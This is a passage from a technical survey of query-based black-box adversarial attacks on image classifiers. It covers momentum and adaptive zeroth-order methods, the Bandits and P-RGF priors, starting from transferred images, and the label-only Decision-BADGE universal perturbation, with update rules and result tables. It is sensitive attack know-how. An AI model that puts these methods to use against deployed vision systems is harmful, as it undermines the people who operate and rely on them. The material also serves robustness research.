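v̂ₜ = max(v̂ₜ₋₁, vₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − αₜ · mₜ / √v̂ₜ)

The maximum keeps a pixel value's step size from rising again, as in MDCS. The projection Π gives more weight to pixel values with larger v̂. Chen, Liu and colleagues proved that the ordinary projection can leave the search stuck, but their example limits the sum of two variables. Their attacks limit each pixel value separately, so both projections clip each value in the same way, and the choice of projection cannot explain any difference in their results.

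The attacks on an Inception v3 used 100 ImageNet images and ran for 1,000 steps, minimising a margin loss plus the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. Every method used the same number of queries per step.

| Method | Success rate | Steps to first success | Final squared L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES with sign steps | 82% | 229 | 84.4 |
| Plain projected steps | 78% | 112 | 58.1 |
| Mirror descent | 76% | 198 | 35.1 |
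| ZO-AdaMM | 78% | 197 | 23.7 |

ZO-AdaMM produced the smallest perturbations, but it was neither the most successful method nor the fastest. It did better at finding one perturbation to use on 100 pictures. After 40,000 steps, its perturbation succeeded on 84% of them, compared with 74% to 79% for the other methods, and was again the smallest.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of momentum, because ZO-AdaMM also adapts its step sizes. The theory does not establish that effect either, because the convergence theorem for constrained non-convex losses, the case closest to an attack, sets the momentum coefficient β₁ to zero.

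#### Why momentum alone may add nothing

Shu and colleagues compared attacks with and without momentum on one MNIST image, with five runs per method. The attack took 15,600 steps on average without momentum and 15,500 with ZO-AdaMM, which uses momentum. Momentum also made no difference on four synthetic test functions.

The denominator √v may explain this. When noise dominates, √v is roughly σ, the typical size of a single noisy estimate. Momentum removes noise from the numerator m but leaves its mean at the true gradient g, so the average step is about αg/σ with or without momentum. The steps are steadier and shorter with momentum, but they make no more progress than they would without it.

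Their own method, R-AdaZO, changes one line:

vₜ = β₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · mₜ²

AdaMI divides by the same kind of average in transfer attacks. With β₁ = 0.9, the denominator shrinks by a factor of up to √19, or about 4.4, and the steps lengthen by the same factor. R-AdaZO needed only 2,900 steps on the MNIST image. An attacker might get much of this gain by raising ZO-AdaMM's learning rate, so the comparison depends on how well each method's rate was chosen.

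*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces ZoAR, another way to reduce the variance of the gradient estimates. ZoAR made an MNIST attack 5.92 times as fast with ZO-AdaMM's update. The speedup was smaller with R-AdaZO's update, probably because R-AdaZO had already removed some of the noise. Both 2025 tests used small images of digits, so they are a poor guide to the speedup against a current commercial model.

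### Carrying information between steps and pixels

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient and has far fewer queries than pixel values. Reducing queries further therefore requires prior information. They used two kinds: the gradient changes slowly from step to step, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

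Their attack, Bandits, keeps a running guess r of the gradient. At each step, the attacker:

1. moves the image a short distance along r, or along its signs under an L-infinity budget;
2. draws a random vector u and measures the loss J at two points, x + ρ(r + κu) and x + ρ(r − κu), where ρ and κ are small constants;
3. corrects the guess using the difference between the two losses.

Under an L2 budget, the correction is

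r ← r + η · [J(x + ρ(r + κu)) − J(x + ρ(r − κu))] / (ρκ) · u

The paper prints this with the opposite sign, which would lower the loss instead of raising it. On a linear loss, r cancels out of the difference, so each correction is an ordinary two-query estimate. The guess accumulates these estimates without decay, like MI-FGSM with μ = 1. Under an L-infinity budget, a different update keeps every component of r between −1 and 1.

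The attacker uses the similarity between neighbouring pixels by dividing the image into square tiles and keeping one value per tile and colour channel. Tiles k pixels wide cut the number of unknowns by a factor of k².

The main test attacked an Inception v3 model on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with at most 10,000 queries each. The query counts below are averages over the pictures that NES also fooled, so harder pictures do not distort them.

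| Attack | L-infinity: failures | L-infinity: queries | L2: failures | L2: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, steps only | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandits, steps and tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Carrying the guess between steps saved 30% of the queries under L-infinity and 18% under L2, and tiles saved more. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) later got mixed results with the running guess in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*. Under their L2 budget, Bandits without tiles used fewer queries per success than NES on two of three networks, but it succeeded less often on all three. On Inception v3, for example, it averaged 1,560 queries against 1,718 for NES, but succeeded 92.4% of the time against 95.5%.

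The attacker can also use the previous estimate as a likely direction for the new gradient. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) analyses an attack that does this. Reusing the estimate makes convergence less sensitive to the learning rate, but in some cases brings no speed-up.

### A surrogate's gradient as a prior

Cheng and colleagues instead took the likely direction from a surrogate. Let s be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length one. Their method, P-RGF, draws each test direction as

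u = √λ · s + √(1 − λ) · w

where w is a random unit vector at right angles to s. The attacker measures the change in the target's loss along n such directions and averages the results as usual. At λ = 1, the attacker follows the surrogate and skips these queries. A λ near zero gives almost ordinary random directions, a method Cheng and colleagues call RGF.

The best λ depends on the cosine similarity a between s and the target's gradient. The attacker can estimate it cheaply: one extra query gives the slope of the target's loss along s, and ten random directions give the approximate length of the target's gradient. If a is negative, the attacker reverses s. Cheng and colleagues proved that the attacker should then

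- avoid s (λ = 0) if a² ≤ 1/(D + 2n − 2);
- use s alone (λ = 1) if a² ≥ (2n − 1)/(D + 2n − 2);
- mix the two otherwise, with more weight on s as a rises.

With their setting of n = 50, the limits on a are as follows.

| Image | Pixel values D | Avoid s below | Use s alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.034 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.177 |
| ImageNet, 299 by 299 | 268,203 | 0.002 | 0.019 |

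Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, found similarities close to zero between surrogate and target gradients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and decided against combining the gradients. Their decision makes more sense for small images than for large ones, because on a large image a surrogate gradient can be almost perpendicular to the target's and still be a better guide than 50 random directions.

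#### Savings, and when the prior hurts

Cheng and colleagues used a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and attacked three other networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The L2 budget allowed a typical change of about 8 per pixel value, and each attack could make at most 10,000 queries. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries over successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
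|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| P-RGF, best λ | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| RGF with tiles | 99.1%, 910 | 100.0%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| P-RGF with tiles, λ = 0.5 | 98.2%, 1,047 | 99.7%, 634 | 99.5%, 552 |
| P-RGF with tiles, best λ | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

Without tiles, the surrogate cut the number of queries by 61% on ResNet-50, the network most similar to it, and by 43% on Inception v3. A fixed λ of 0.5 lowered the success rate in every case, and with tiles it also raised the number of queries on all three networks.

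A surrogate prior hurts the attack when the surrogate's gradient is poorly aligned with the target's and the attacker still gives it a large weight. If s is perpendicular to the target's gradient, the formulas of Cheng and colleagues imply that λ = 0.5 wastes half the directions. They also found that the surrogate's gradient was useful at first but became less so as the attack changed the image, so even a well-chosen fixed λ eventually becomes too large.

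They also tested defences that Uesato and colleagues had broken with far more computation. With at most 10,000 queries, the success rates were:

| Attack | JPEG compression | Random resizing and padding | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 40.0% | 9.6% | 46.0% |
| RGF | 41.5% | 19.5% | 50.3% |
| P-RGF | 61.4% | 60.4% | 51.4% |
| RGF with tiles | 70.4% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| P-RGF with tiles | 81.1% | 82.3% | 89.6% |

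The surrogate helped most against random resizing, possibly because the defence adds noise to the target's scores but not to the surrogate's gradient. The surrogate added only about one point against HGD unless the attacker also used tiles.

### Starting from a transferred image

A surrogate can also supply the starting point for a query attack. Suya and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps on several surrogates and submitted the resulting image to the target. If that image failed, they started a query attack from it, but still measured the perturbation budget from the original image. They tested NES and AutoZOOM, which both estimate gradients along random directions.

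The attacks on ordinary networks tried to make the network predict the least likely class, while those on the adversarially trained network tried to make it predict any wrong class. The perturbation budget was ε = 12.75 on both datasets below. Query counts are the total number of queries, including those from failed attacks, divided by the number of adversarial examples found.

| Target | Direct transfer | Query attack | Original start | Transferred start |
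|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 63.6% | NES | 1,091 | 340 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.4% | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 |
| CIFAR-10, adv. trained | 10.1% | AutoZOOM | 2,632 | 2,532 |
| CIFAR-10, adv. trained | 10.1% | NES | 7,371 | 7,317 |

(The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet picture, which cannot be right because the averages exceed it.)

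Starting from the transfer attack's output cut queries by 69% to 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and by 23% to 32% on ImageNet. Some of this reduction came from images that transferred directly and needed only one query. With those images excluded, NES still needed 43% fewer queries on CIFAR-10 and 21% fewer on ImageNet, so the output of a failed transfer attack is often a useful starting point.

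The saving almost disappeared on the adversarially trained network. With AutoZOOM, starting from the transferred image was worse than starting from the original for 269 of 1,000 pictures. Replacing the ordinary surrogates with two adversarially trained ones raised the saving from 3.8% to 20.5% for AutoZOOM and from 0.7% to 32.1% for NES. The same replacement cut the saving by more than half against the ordinary network, so an attacker who does not know how the target was trained cannot be sure which surrogates to use.

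Suya and colleagues built their starting images without momentum, although they expected momentum to be compatible with their method. With MI-FGSM, more images would probably transfer directly to ordinary networks, but their results do not show whether the images that fail to transfer would also be better starting points.

### Decision-BADGE: SPSA and Adam with labels only

All the attacks above use the target's scores. When the target returns only labels, SPSA usually measures a difference of zero on a single image. *Decision-BADGE* (Yu, Jeon and Hwang, 2023) avoids this problem by searching for a universal perturbation, a single pattern p that fools the model when added to many different images.

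They measured the share of a batch of 256 images that the model still classifies correctly. Some of these images lie close to a class boundary, so a small change in p can flip a few labels. If 150 images stay correct with p + u and 154 with p − u, the attacker learns that p + u is the better direction. Each update works as follows:

1. Take a new batch and draw u, with components of +δ or −δ at random.
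2. Compute d = [accuracy with p − u, minus accuracy with p + u] / γ, where γ is a constant.
3. Update Adam's running averages of d and d², with β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.999, and correct them for their start at zero to get m̂ and v̂.
4. Replace p with p + α · (m̂/√v̂)/u, dividing by each component of u, and return it to the budget.

With about 200,000 updates against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 21.0% with one image per batch to 83.4% with 32 images and 87.7% with 256. Larger batches make up for nearly all the information lost by using labels instead of scores. In a test of both, the best score-based version reached 88.2% and the label-based version 87.2%.

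#### What the adaptive momentum adds

In the printed algorithm, d is a scalar, so Adam averages accuracy differences measured along unrelated directions and applies the result to the newest direction u. If the differences are independent and follow the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution, about one update in six moves p against the direction indicated by the latest measurement. Reducing noise would require averaging the vectors d/u instead. The average of d² is still useful because it adjusts the step length to the usual size of the differences.

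In 20 attacks on a small vision transformer, Yu and colleagues found that adding Adam made SPSA converge more steadily but slightly lowered its final success rate.

#### Results and cost

In the main comparison, each attack made 156,000 updates with ε = 10. DUAttack is an earlier label-only method for universal perturbations. The last column gives results for random noise with the same L2 norm as Decision-BADGE's pattern.

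| Target | Decision-BADGE | DUAttack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.9% | 85.1% | 10.5% |
| VGG-19 | 63.5% | 59.6% | 10.1% |
| ViT-T | 57.7% | 36.2% | 7.0% |
| Swin-T | 65.7% | 42.7% | 11.0% |

With two batches of 256 images per update, the attack needs about 80 million label queries. These took under two hours for ResNet-18 on the researchers' own machine, but would cost about $190,000 at Clarifai's 2018 price. Batches of 32 would need one eighth as many queries for the same number of updates and lower the success rate by only about four percentage points. The attacker makes these queries only once and can then add the pattern to any number of new images.

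### Newer uses of surrogates

*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) describes a later attack whose search tries the surrogate's gradient first, then other directions drawn from the surrogate. These other directions let the search continue when the gradient doesn't point in a useful direction.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses gradients from one or more surrogate models in attacks where only the target model's predicted labels are available. The method uses slightly more queries per gradient estimate but makes each estimate much more accurate, and it beat 11 other attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

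Other methods learn their prior in advance. DifAttack, for example, trains a network on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate an image's adversarial features from its visible content, then uses queries to adjust only the adversarial features. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) points out that many such attacks depend on a surrogate that resembles the target or on extra training. An attacker who has neither must rely on the target's responses to queries, as Bandits does.
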